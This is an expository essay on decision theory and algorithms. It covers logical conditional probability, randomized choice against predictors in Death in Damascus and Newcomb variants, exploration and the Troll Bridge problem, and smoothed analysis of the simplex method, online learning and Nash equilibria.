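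Garrabrant proves a limit to how far this can go in *No Good Logical Conditional Probability*. Suppose we assign a probability to every sentence given every consistent set of assumptions, including infinite sets. Suppose also that these probabilities obey the usual laws, and that adding assumptions that a sentence implies never lowers the probability of that sentence. Then some sentence will get probability 1 given assumptions that do not prove it.

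The proof builds a misleading list of assumptions. It starts with a sentence s that logic leaves open. Each step takes another sentence r that remains open even if s and all previous assumptions are true. Given s and those assumptions, either r or its negation has a probability of at most one half. If r does, the step adds the assumption "if s, then r". Otherwise, it adds "if s, then not r".

Each new assumption removes at least half of the remaining probability of s but none of the probability of "not s", because "not s" makes the assumption true. The odds of s therefore at least halve at each step. If they start at 1 to 1, they are at most 1 to 1,024 after ten steps. Given the whole infinite list, s must have probability 0, although the list neither proves nor refutes s.

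This doesn't contradict the theorem about conditioning logical inductors, which applies only to lists of assumptions that a program can produce. If s is consistent with such a list, an inductor's limiting probability for s together with the first n assumptions stays above some fixed positive number for every n. Garrabrant's construction, applied to the same limiting beliefs, would make that probability less than 2^(−n), so no program can produce the misleading list for a logical inductor.

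Commenters on the post disagreed about how much the result matters. One argued that a good theory of conditional probability need not handle sets of assumptions that no program can list. Another pointed out that the sentences in such a set can be simple, such as claims that various numbers have some undefined property, and that only the system's own probabilities make the list uncomputable. This commenter found that worrying because we want such a system to reason about computations that take more resources than it uses, and these could include computing its own probabilities.

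## Randomized choice when the choice is predicted

An agent with good beliefs must still decide how to act on them, and it faces two problems if its actions are predictable. Someone else may predict an action and prepare for it, or the agent may predict its own action and lose any basis for judging the alternatives. Randomizing is a common remedy for both.

### Death in Damascus

A man in Damascus learns that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow. Death chose the place long ago by predicting where the man would be, and Death's predictions are almost always right. The man can stay or ride to Aleppo, and he survives only if Death is waiting in the other city. Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought this story into decision theory in the 1970s. If survival is worth 10 and death 0, the payoffs are:

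| | Death waits in Damascus | Death waits in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Ride to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |

Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an action by what it would cause. The man cannot change where Death is, so he uses his current probability x that Death is in Damascus. Staying is then worth 10(1 − x) and riding to Aleppo 10x. But if he becomes sure that he will stay, x rises to almost 1 and Aleppo looks better. If he becomes sure that he will ride, Damascus looks better. Philosophers call a choice ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent who is sure of making it, so neither staying nor riding is ratifiable.

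Suppose the man stays with probability 1/2, and Death can predict this probability but not the outcome. Then x is 1/2 and each city is worth 5, so the even mixture is ratifiable. It is also the best policy, as Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. A man who stays with probability p survives with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. If meeting Death in Aleppo were worth 5 instead of 0, the best policy and the only ratifiable one would be to ride to Aleppo with probability 2/3.

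Ratifiable policies are not always so good. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds a small prize. A predictor has put a large prize in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to leave the transparent one. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the agent cannot change what they contain. Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence about the prediction. It recommends taking only the opaque box, because agents who do so usually find the large prize.

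Bell and colleagues use a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box holds 5 and the agent takes the opaque box alone with probability p. The predictor knows p and puts 10 in the opaque box with the same probability. Taking only the opaque box earns 10p on average and taking both earns 10p + 5, so only taking both is ratifiable. Yet the policy's average payoff is 5 + 5p, which rises from 5 for an agent who always takes both boxes to 10 for one who always takes only the opaque box.

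### Acting on the coin's verdict

Even in Damascus, the man has no reason to follow the coin toss once the coin has landed, because both cities are still worth 5. He has no reason to ignore it either. An agent that breaks every tie alphabetically also complies with causal decision theory, and Death can predict where such an agent will go.

Brian Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius, James Joyce and other philosophers answer by looking at how the man deliberates. Suppose he is 60 percent inclined to stay. He then thinks Death is in Damascus with probability 0.6, so staying is worth 4 and riding is worth 6, and his inclination shifts towards Aleppo. This shifting stops only when he is evenly divided. On this view, an agent should apply causal decision theory to the beliefs it has at the end of deliberation, not the ones it started with. Joyce holds that either city is then permissible and the man simply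 picks one. Arntzenius treats the balanced state itself as a mixed decision. Harper writes that the agent "will have reasoned herself into becoming a chance device".

This reply works if Death cannot foresee how an evenly divided mind will break the tie. Arif Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) assumes that Death can, and adds a merchant who sells, for a small fee, the toss of a coin that Death cannot foresee. If the fee is 1, tossing is worth 4. The values of the two cities, 10(1 − x) and 10x, add to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. A causal decision theorist therefore never buys the toss, as Lu derives in *On Dicing with Death*. But people who choose a city for themselves almost always die, while those who buy the toss survive half the time. Ahmed concludes that causal decision theory is wrong.

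A blog post by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, also called *Dicing with death*, separates four cases. With a fee of 1, the average payoffs are:

| What Death can foresee | Causal theorist, evenly divided | Evidential theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 4 |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's objection needs the third case, but Schwarz argues that causal decision theory does not recommend being evenly divided there. A man who knows he is evenly divided knows that Death will be wherever he ends up, so remaining undecided is worth 0, while going straight to either city looks worth 5. Choosing a city is still unstable. Tossing the coin is also unstable, because a man who is sure to toss it could go straight to Aleppo with the same chance of survival and save the fee. No option is ratifiable, which Schwarz admits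 is awkward. Causal decision theory might then have nothing to recommend, or it might need an extra rule for choosing among unstable options. Tossing the coin would be the best option under the rule he considers.

Schwarz also questions the intuition behind the example. Suppose the man loses both arms if he tosses the coin. If he is sure to toss it, he can see that Death's location does not depend on where the coin will send him, and that walking to Aleppo without tossing it would be just as safe. This holds for a single unexpected departure from the plan, but he cannot adopt it as a policy, because a man who regularly reasons this way becomes predictable again. Lu instead objects that the story needs an explanation of how Death foresees everything about the man's choice except the coin, and argues that the case for tossing weakens once one is given. Solomon writes in *Risk-averse Causalists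 aren't so easily frustrated* that it is still an open problem how causal decision theorists should respond to unstable choices of this kind.

### A buyer who expects a profit and makes a loss

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) replaces Death with a seller who has something to gain. She offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are right 75 percent of the time, and the buyer knows all this.

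At least one box contains money whatever the seller predicted, so the buyer's probabilities that each box is full add up to at least 1. He therefore assigns at least one box a probability of 1/2 or more of being full, which makes it look worth at least $1.50. A causal decision theorist buys that box. But the box he buys contains money only when the seller predicted wrongly, so on average it is worth 75 cents and he loses 25 cents.

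The loss becomes certain if the seller also approaches him the day before and offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. He knows he will otherwise buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He could have refused both offers and kept all his money.

If the buyer chose a box by tossing a coin whose outcome the seller could not predict, his box would be full half the time and he would gain 50 cents on average. But if she can see him toss a coin, she can empty both boxes whenever he does. Tossing then costs him a dollar, so he chooses deliberately and faces the original problem again.

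Suppose instead that the seller predicts only whether the buyer will toss a coin, and leaves both boxes empty if she expects him to. Then no option is ratifiable. A buyer who is sure to toss would rather buy nothing. One who is sure to buy nothing expects both boxes to be full, so he would rather buy one. One who is sure to buy a particular box would rather buy the other. The seller's reaction again has a jump, because she treats a buyer who is certain to take the first box quite differently from one who takes it with probability 0.9999. Bell and colleagues use Kakutani's theorem to prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if payoffs change continuously with the agent's probabilities. One would therefore exist here if the punishment increased gradually with the amount of randomness.

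The scheme doesn't need a very good predictor either. If the seller is right 60 percent of the time, she can put $2.40 in the boxes. The buyer values one of them at $1.20 or more, but the box he buys is worth 96 cents on average. Few people are unpredictable enough to be safe from the scheme. By 2020, one online rock-paper-scissors program had played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61 percent more often than it lost.

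The buyer can avoid the loss without a coin by keeping his dollar. Evidential decision theory recommends this, and so does the functional decision theory that Soares and Levinstein (2017) propose in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, in which agents ask which output of their decision procedure would be best. A causal decision theorist could also use several probability distributions and judge each box by the one least favourable to it. Since each box is probably empty under one of the distributions, he would buy neither, though he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider their example devastating for orthodox causal decision theory, and this seems fair as long as the buyer is predictable. The usual defence of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, that a predictor has already decided to reward irrational people, is much weaker here because nobody forces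 the buyer to trade.

### Five dollars or ten

An agent that predicts itself can go wrong even when no other agent is involved. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that cares only about money and must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It knows its own code and the code of its world, which pays out the value of whichever bill it takes. The agent spends a long time searching for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x dollars, and if I take the $10, I get y dollars", where x is greater than y. If it finds such a proof, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10.

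The search unexpectedly succeeds. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing".

1. Suppose S is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof that favours the $5, and takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the agent gets $5.
3. The second half is true as well. The agent does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false premise is always true.
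4. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's axioms can prove this, so by Löb's theorem they also prove S.

The agent therefore takes the $5. Every step is correct, and S is true. The mistake is to read S as a description of what would happen if the agent took the $10, when S is true only because the agent does not take it. More time to think does not help, because the agent needs a long search to find the proof.

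One can design the agent to search for proofs about both bills, shortest first, and accept the first one it finds. In this simple world, it finds the obvious proof and takes the $10. But if the world's code is harder to analyse, the misleading proof may be shorter.

Probabilities do not automatically solve the problem. The expected payoff of the $10 bill, given that the agent takes it, is a fraction whose denominator is the probability of taking it. If the agent is sure it will take the $5, the fraction is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A little uncertainty about its hardware makes the fraction defined, but the result can still mislead the agent. For example, a robot might always turn left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits, which happens on one trip in a million and tends to make the robot crash. Given that the robot turns right, it is almost certainly damaged, so it correctly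 expects a crash after a right turn. If this is why it always turns left, it may be avoiding a shorter road that is safe for an undamaged robot.

### Learning from random actions

The robot needs to turn right sometimes for reasons unrelated to damage. In epsilon-exploration, an agent picks its action at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise takes the action it thinks best.

Suppose ε is 0.02, so the agent picks each bill at random in 1 percent of rounds, and suppose it starts out believing the $10 bill is worthless. After 1,000 rounds, it has taken that bill about ten times and received $10 each time. The denominator of the conditional expectation is now 0.01 instead of zero, and the expectation is $10. From then on, the agent takes the $10 in 99 percent of rounds. Continuing to explore costs it 5 cents per round on average.

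The agent must not be able to foresee when it will explore. If it knew that a round was ordinary, it could treat what happened when it explored as a separate case and keep believing that the $10 is worthless in ordinary rounds.

Agents that work with proofs can do something similar without randomness. They can follow what Demski's essay *Troll Bridge* calls the chicken rule, which is to immediately take any action they prove they will not take. If the axioms proved that the agent would leave the $10 bill, it would take the bill, and the axioms could prove that too, which would make them inconsistent. So if the axioms are consistent, no such proof exists, the agent never has to use the rule, and the argument for S no longer works.

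Random exploration has problems that this rule avoids. *Musings on Exploration* points out that errors about rare actions grow when we divide by a small probability. If an agent takes an action in 1 percent of rounds, an error of 0.001 in its probability of "taking the action and succeeding" becomes an error of 0.1 in its probability of success given that it takes the action. Irreversible actions are a greater danger. An agent that launches a nuclear arsenal with probability one in a thousand each day has about a 97 percent chance of doing so within ten years.

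The essay therefore recommends exploring only when the expected value of the information is worth the risk, and asking a human about possible traps early on. A commenter suggests that an agent could instead simulate simpler agents and learn from their exploration, so that few agents would have to take the risk themselves.

### When a random act teaches the wrong lesson

By exploring, an agent learns what happens when it takes an action unexpectedly. If others respond to its policy, the same action may have different results once the agent takes it regularly.

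Suppose an agent repeatedly faces the version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of 5 and 10. It takes one box in 95 percent of rounds and explores by taking both in the other 5 percent. The predictor fills the opaque box 95 percent of the time, so taking one box earns 9.5 on average and taking both earns 14.5. The agent concludes that taking both is better and makes this its usual choice. The predictor then fills the box only 5 percent of the time, so taking one box earns 0.5 on average and taking both earns 5.5. This seems to confirm the decision, but the agent's average payoff has fallen from 9.75 to 5.25. The agent estimated each payoff accurately but did not measure how the predictor would respond to a change of policy.

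Bell and colleagues expect the same problem with self-driving cars. If a company randomly chooses each day whether its cars drive carefully or aggressively, other drivers cannot tell which to expect, and the trial may favour careful driving. But when every car is always careful and everyone knows it, other drivers may cut in front of them more often. Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A rare random theft might go unpunished as an anomaly, but an applicant who firmly intended to steal would not be hired.

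A predictor can also punish exploration. In the version of the Troll Bridge problem in *Musings on Exploration*, an agent gets 0.5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 1 for crossing. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, exactly when the agent crosses to explore. An agent that initially values crossing at 0.4 crosses only to explore, gets 0 each time, and becomes more certain that crossing is bad. An agent that starts at 0.8 crosses deliberately and gets 1. If 98 percent of rounds are deliberate crossings and 1 percent are exploratory ones, its crossings earn 0.99 on average. Each agent's results confirm its belief about whether crossing is better than staying, but the first agent earns about half as much as the second.

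*Musings on Exploration* calls this test unfair, because everyone learns what causes what through random trials, and one could invent a troll to defeat almost any method of exploring. The complaint is reasonable for agents that learn only from experience, and Demski largely agrees. The original version of the problem, which concerns agents that also reason about themselves, is harder to dismiss.

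In that version, staying is worth 0, a safe crossing 10, and an explosion −10. The agent follows a probabilistic chicken rule. It crosses if it gives crossing probability 0, and stays if it gives staying probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays if the two are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first clause. Demski credits the following argument to Sam Eisenstat:

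1. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing would lead to −10, and suppose that it crosses anyway.
2. It was certain that crossing was worth −10 and staying 0, so it did not cross for the expected payoff. It must have crossed because of the first clause.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent does get −10.
4. So if it is provable that crossing leads to −10, then crossing leads to −10. By Löb's theorem, this is provable.

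The agent never crosses. It would refuse even if it stood to lose only a millionth of a point in an explosion, because the argument does not depend on the size of the loss. Random exploration does not help if the troll punishes that too. An agent based on a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 points each round, until it discovers the proof and stops.

One reader argued that the agent's reasoning is sane, because an agent that crosses only after a proof would be relying on axioms that prove their own consistency, and only inconsistent axioms do that. Demski replies that a chess player should work out what a move leads to before deciding that only a lunatic would make it. The reply is convincing for the probabilistic agent, which should be able to weigh a small chance that its logic is unsound against a gain of 10. But simply removing the chicken rule would again allow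 the misleading proofs about the $10 bill.

### What learners converge to

Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate the payoff of each action and increasingly favour the one with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable. The learner therefore cannot settle on taking one box in their version of Newcomb's problem.

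The loss can be much larger than in that example. Suppose an agent takes the first of two actions with probability p. The second action gives a reward of −100(p − 1/2)², and the first always gives 1 more. The best policy is p = 0.505, which earns about 0.5 per round. But whatever p is, the agent learns that the first action is better, so the only ratifiable policy is to take it every time, which earns −24.

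An agent may also be unable to reach a ratifiable policy. In Death in Damascus, an agent that explores with a small probability and otherwise takes the apparently better action never mixes evenly, so it never settles on a policy. It mostly stays in Damascus until Aleppo looks better, then mostly rides to Aleppo until Damascus looks better. If it goes to the less favoured city in 5 percent of rounds, it earns 0.95 on average, compared with 5 for tossing a coin. This is true even if it spends half its days in each city over the years, because Death predicts its policy for each day.

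Learners can do better if they choose more smoothly, taking a slightly better action only slightly more often. In experiments where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5, such learners reliably found the right probabilities if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which these learners almost surely never settle. The only ratifiable policy is to mix evenly, and whenever a learner comes close to it, its own estimates move it away. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, where a loss is ten times as large as a win, exploring learners went through ever longer cycles.

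*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) changes the standard of success instead. In its main example, a safe option always pays 1/2, and a risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent therefore gets 0 if it takes the risky option and misses out on 1 if it takes the safe one, so it cannot both know the two values and always take the better option.

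Low regret is a poor goal here. An agent that always takes the safe option earns 1/2 per round, but the risky option would have paid 1 each time, so the agent's regret is also 1/2. Alternating between the options would cut both its regret and its earnings to 1/4 per round. That is the lowest regret a deterministic agent can achieve, but an agent with a private coin can reduce its regret per round to zero. Oesterheld and colleagues find it implausible to require a rational agent to minimize regret, since doing so can mean minimizing what it earns.

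They propose two requirements. First, the agent estimates its earnings in each round, and in the long run these estimates must not exceed its actual earnings on average. Second, the agent considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a payoff, and it must keep testing the recommendations of any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate. It may go on rejecting such a hypothesis only if the total amount by which payoffs in these tests fall short of the promises grows without limit.

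One hypothesis recommends the safe option and promises 1/2. This promise is always kept, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 1/2. Its average earnings must then also reach 1/2, which is possible only if it takes the safe option almost all the time. The agent learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem in the same way. It does not need to randomize or to estimate what the options it did not take would have paid.

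An auction can make such an agent's decisions. Hypotheses bid for control of each decision, and the winner pays what it promised and receives what the agent earns. Every hypothesis gets a small allowance whose total grows without limit, so it can afford to be tested again after failing, and these tests replace random exploration.

The agent can still learn the value of a coin that someone offers it. If one option has a random payoff with a known average, the agent comes to earn at least that average. If Ahmed's problem were repeated, the agent would therefore learn to buy the toss, provided that Death cannot foresee the result. All these guarantees concern the long run, and they allow many outcomes when several such agents meet. Two of them can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but other pairs that meet the same standard can settle on almost any outcome that gives each player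 more than it could guarantee itself without randomizing.

Another approach is to evaluate whole policies, including their effect on the predictor. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent that does this. In their Newcomb's problem, the prizes are 10 and 1. If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, always taking one box earns 9 on average and always taking both earns 2. Their agent takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55 percent, which is optimal, and it also finds the right mixtures in both versions of Death in Damascus. The agent is given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it does not have to learn anything in these problems.

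The same agent does learn in a separate experiment, where the higher-reward action of two may be a trap that occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The agent plans for the worst case instead of assigning the trap a probability. When 99 percent of worlds contained a trap, its catastrophe rate was 4 percent, compared with 65 percent for a Bayesian learner whose prior probability of a trap was 1 percent. Switching that learner to Thompson sampling hardly helped. But when 99 percent of worlds were safe, the cautious agent's median regret was about 40, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian learner with the right prior.

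## Smoothed analysis: when the worst case is fragile, and when it is not

An agent that plans for the worst case gives up a lot when the worst case almost never occurs, as the cautious learner did in worlds without traps. Judging algorithms by their slowest input has a similar problem, because some algorithms are extremely slow on a few contrived inputs but fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis in 2001 to deal with such cases.

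Let C(x) be an algorithm's running time on input x. Its worst-case cost is the largest value of C(x), and its average-case cost is the expected value of C(x) when x comes from some fixed distribution. Its smoothed cost is

max over x of E[C(x + σg)],

where g is random noise and σ sets the size of the disturbance. An adversary who knows the algorithm picks x, but cannot foresee the noise. If σ is 0, this is the worst-case cost. If σ is so large that the noise swamps x, it is an average-case cost.

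Suppose a program takes one second on every number between 0 and 1, except those within a billionth of 0.37, which take a million seconds. Its worst-case running time is a million seconds, and its average running time on a random number is 1.002 seconds. If a random error of up to 0.01 in either direction shifts every input, the shifted input falls in the slow region at most once in ten million runs, so the smoothed running time is about 1.1 seconds. Now suppose the slow region stretches from 0.36 to 0.38. An adversary can choose 0.37, and every shifted input stays in the slow region, so the smoothed running time is still a million seconds.

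### Climbing a squashed cube

Spielman and Teng's main example was linear programming, the problem of maximizing a weighted sum of d variables subject to n linear constraints. For example, a factory might maximize its profit given limits on labour and materials. The points that satisfy all the constraints form a polyhedron, a shape with flat faces. The simplex method, in use since 1948, moves from one corner to a neighbouring corner that increases the sum, until no neighbour is better. A pivot rule decides which neighbour comes next. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) reports that, in practice, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem.

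In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty found inputs on which the simplex method's number of steps grows exponentially with the number of variables. Their task is to maximize x_d, where x₁ is between 0 and 1 and every later variable x_j is between εx_{j−1} and 1 − εx_{j−1}. For small ε, the polyhedron is a slightly squashed cube with 2^d corners. With three variables and ε = 1/4, the corners have heights (values of x₃) 0, 1/16, 3/16, 1/4, 3/4, 13/16, 15/16 and 1. Bland's rule, which takes the first improving direction on a fixed list, can visit all eight in this order, although a single edge joins the lowest corner to the highest. With 50 variables, the same climb takes about 10^15 steps, or 36 years at a million steps per second.

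Spielman and Teng scaled each constraint so that its coefficients had a length of at most 1, then added independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the constraints. They proved that a version of the simplex method then takes an expected time of at most about σ^(−30) d^55 n^86. This is far too large to predict real running times, but it is polynomial. Bach and Huiberts give the best known bound, which is about

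σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4)

steps, plus a term that does not depend on σ. Reducing the noise to a hundredth of its size multiplies the original bound by 10^60 and the new one by at most 10. They also construct disturbed problems on which every simplex method may need about σ^(−1/2) steps, because even the shortest path between some corners is that long. The dependence on σ is therefore optimal, apart from logarithmic factors.

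The proofs use the polyhedron's shadow on a plane that contains two objectives, one whose best corner is already known and the one to be maximized. The shadow is a polygon, and the method follows its boundary, so it takes at most as many steps as the polygon has corners. A polygon of limited size with a huge number of corners must have many that are almost flat or extremely close together. Random changes to the constraints usually destroy such arrangements.

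This noise comes from nature, but the algorithm can add randomness of its own. Earlier proofs fixed both objectives in advance and relied on the noise in the constraints to keep the plane from lining up badly with the polyhedron. Bach and Huiberts draw one of the objectives at random, which removes a factor of 1/σ from the bound. The algorithm's randomness is not known to be enough by itself. The fastest known simplex method for inputs without noise is also randomized, but the bound on its expected number of steps is larger than any polynomial.

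Linear programming itself was never the obstacle. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan found a different method that takes polynomial time on every input.

### Noise of the wrong kind

Whether the Klee–Minty inputs are fragile depends on which numbers the noise changes. Bach, Black and colleagues point out in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025) that in most practical linear programs, fewer than 0.1 percent of the coefficients are non-zero. Spielman and Teng's noise makes every coefficient non-zero, so the perturbed problems do not resemble the practical ones.

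The worst case survives small noise that leaves the zeros unchanged. The Klee–Minty construction works for any ε between 0 and 1/2, and the different occurrences of ε need not be equal. An adversary can therefore start with ε = 1/4 everywhere, and small changes to the non-zero numbers still leave a squashed cube on which Bland's rule takes exponentially many steps. The adversary does not need to know the noise in advance, because nearby inputs with the same zeros are also slow, as in the wide slow region around 0.37.

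Bach and colleagues also doubt that independent noise represents measurement error. They note that in one standard test problem, changing the irregular-looking coefficients of a single constraint by 0.1 percent makes the original solution violate that constraint by an average of 150 percent of its limit. The coefficients evidently depend on one another in ways that independent noise destroys. The theory also gives better guarantees for noisier data, whereas makers of linear programming software advise users to enter data as precisely as possible.

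Bach and colleagues propose modeling what the software actually does. Good implementations accept tiny violations of the constraints, and some deliberately perturb the constraints' bounds. Under assumptions about scaling drawn from manuals, source code and interviews with developers, they prove that a simplex method of this kind runs in expected polynomial time. This is a better explanation of the method's success because the noise comes from the program, so the user's data need not be noisy.

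### Learning a threshold

Smoothing can also remove an impossibility in learning. Suppose a learner sees a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 and must predict whether each lies above or below an unknown threshold. The adversary starts with 0.5. If the learner says "above", the adversary answers "below", so the threshold must be between 0.5 and 1, and the next number is 0.75. The adversary keeps bisecting the remaining interval in this way, which makes a deterministic learner wrong in all T rounds. Some threshold still fits every answer, so the regret is T.

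Randomizing hardly helps the learner. If the adversary knows the learner's probabilities, it can always give the answer the learner thinks less likely, so the learner still makes at least T/2 mistakes on average. The weighted-expert method fails because the learner would need N = 2^T thresholds as experts to cover every sequence of T answers. The bound of 2√(T ln N) is then about 1.7T, which is more than the T mistakes the learner could possibly make.

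Theorists describe this difficulty with two measures of a hypothesis class. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on every deterministic learner while some hypothesis in the class remains correct. It is infinite for thresholds. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds, because a threshold cannot lie below the lower of two points and also above the higher one. A finite VC dimension is enough for learning from independent random examples, but not against an adversary who picks exact points.

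In *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021) require the adversary to choose a probability distribution from which the next point is drawn, with a density at most 1/σ times that of the uniform distribution. If σ is 0.01, the adversary must spread its choice over at least 1 percent of the interval. It can still react to all previous points and predictions, and choose the labels as it likes. But after 20 halvings, the interval it is aiming for is about a millionth long, and the next point lands there with probability at most one in 10,000.

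For a class with VC dimension d, they prove that some learner has an expected regret of at most about

√(T d ln(T/(dσ))) + d ln(T/(dσ)).

They also show that for some classes, no learner can do much better. Because σ appears only inside a logarithm, even very slight smoothing makes the regret per round approach zero in the long run.

For thresholds, let T be a million and σ be 0.01. The learner uses only 100 million evenly spaced thresholds as experts. The weighted-expert method then has a regret of at most about 8,600 compared with the best of these. The best threshold overall may lie between two of them, but it labels points differently from the nearest of them only in the gap between the two. Each point in that gap therefore adds at most one mistake to the learner's regret.

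If the adversary had to choose all its distributions in advance, we would expect only about one point to land in any given gap over the million rounds. An adversary that reacts to earlier draws is harder to analyse. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020) explains that the standard proof then fails, because the points are no longer independent and the adversary could keep aiming near gaps that are already unusually full.

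Haghtalab and colleagues solve this by comparing the adversary's points with a larger set that it cannot influence. Suppose that in each round, nature draws 2,000 points uniformly and goes through them in order. It accepts each point with probability σ times the adversary's chosen density there, a product that never exceeds 1, and stops at the first point it accepts. The accepted point has exactly the distribution the adversary chose. Each draw has an overall 0.01 probability of being accepted, so the chance that nature rejects all 2,000 in even one of the million rounds is below one in 500. The adversary's points are therefore almost certainly all among two billion uniform draws. On average, about 20 of these draws fall in each gap, and even the fullest gap has about 50, so the learner's regret increases by at most about 50.

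The method is slow for richer classes because the list of experts can become very large. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Smoothed Online Learning for Generalized Linear Functions* (2022) describes later algorithms that do not need the list if they can call a routine that finds the best hypothesis for given data. It also credits Rakhlin and colleagues with proposing smoothed adversaries in 2011.

In another problem that Haghtalab and colleagues study, bounded density is not enough. An algorithm receives vectors of length at most 1 and must immediately add each one to a running total or subtract it, keeping every coordinate of the total small. An adversary can always send a vector at right angles to the current total. By Pythagoras's theorem, the total then gets longer whichever sign the algorithm chooses. After 10,000 vectors of length 1 in four dimensions, its length is 100, so some coordinate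 is at least 50 in absolute value. A smoothed adversary can instead draw each vector from a thin slice around the directions at right angles to the total. The slice is wide enough to satisfy a density limit, yet the total's length still grows like √T, where T is the number of vectors. If the distributions must also be spread equally in all directions, an algorithm can keep every coordinate down to about the square of log T. Noise can therefore fail to help the algorithm when the adversary still controls how much of each vector lies along the current total.

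### Games that stay hard

Kakutani's theorem implies that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but finding one can be hard even for two players. The standard way to measure this difficulty uses a problem called End of a Line. In an enormous network, every point has at most one arrow leading in and one leading out, and two circuits compute the next and the previous point. Given a point where a line starts, the task is to find another point where a line starts or ends. Such a point must exist because the network is finite, but following the line to it could take exponentially many steps. PPAD is the class of problems that can be translated into End of a Line, and a problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD.

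Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng showed in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) that it is PPAD-hard to find even an approximate equilibrium of a game with n actions per player, where neither player can gain more than n^(−c) by deviating, for any fixed c above 0. This also rules out a smoothed polynomial algorithm, meaning one that finds an equilibrium after noise changes every payoff by at most σ, in time polynomial in n and 1/σ. The noise changes each action's expected payoff by at most σ, so if the players use an equilibrium of the disturbed game in the original game, neither can gain more than 2σ by deviating. With σ = n^(−c)/2, the algorithm would therefore solve the hard problem in polynomial time.

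Chen, Deng and Teng conjectured that larger noise, of constant size such as 0.01, would make the problem easy. The argument above does not settle this, because finding an equilibrium to within a constant error is much easier, taking about n^(log n) time. The conjecture was plausible because, if all the payoffs are independent random numbers, there is about a 63 percent chance that some pair of definite actions is already an equilibrium, and a program can find it by checking every pair.

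In *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria* (2020), Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues refuted the conjecture by designing games in which the noise averages out. They start with a hard game and replace each action with many copies. Suppose the opponent spreads its choice evenly over 10,000 copies, and independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 disturbs each payoff. The noise in the average payoff then has a standard deviation of only about 0.001, while the original game's payoffs keep their full size.

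This works only if the players spread their choices over many actions, but noise might create an equilibrium that uses just a few. Boodaghians and colleagues therefore add a large random zero-sum game. In such a game, a pair of actions that is exceptionally good for one player is exceptionally bad for the other, who will want to switch. They prove that, with high probability, every equilibrium of the combined game is well spread, even with the noise. Because an equilibrium depends on the noise, they also have to show that the noise averages out for all well-spread strategies at once. Adding up the probabilities of each action's copies then gives an approximate equilibrium of the hard game.

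The adversary can protect the payoffs by repeating them, without having to predict the noise. This works even when the noise is polynomially larger than the original payoffs.

Finding an equilibrium can also remain hard under a weaker equilibrium condition. *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023) shows that finding a sufficiently accurate equilibrium is still PPAD-hard when players need only resist deviations that spread over at least a sixth of the actions.

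### Which assumptions survived October 2026

Nobody has proved that PPAD-hard problems take more than polynomial time, so both smoothed results assume that randomized programs cannot solve every PPAD problem in polynomial time (formally, that PPAD is not contained in RP). For some unusual noise distributions, Boodaghians and colleagues must also assume this of programs that receive a short list of helpful facts for each input size.

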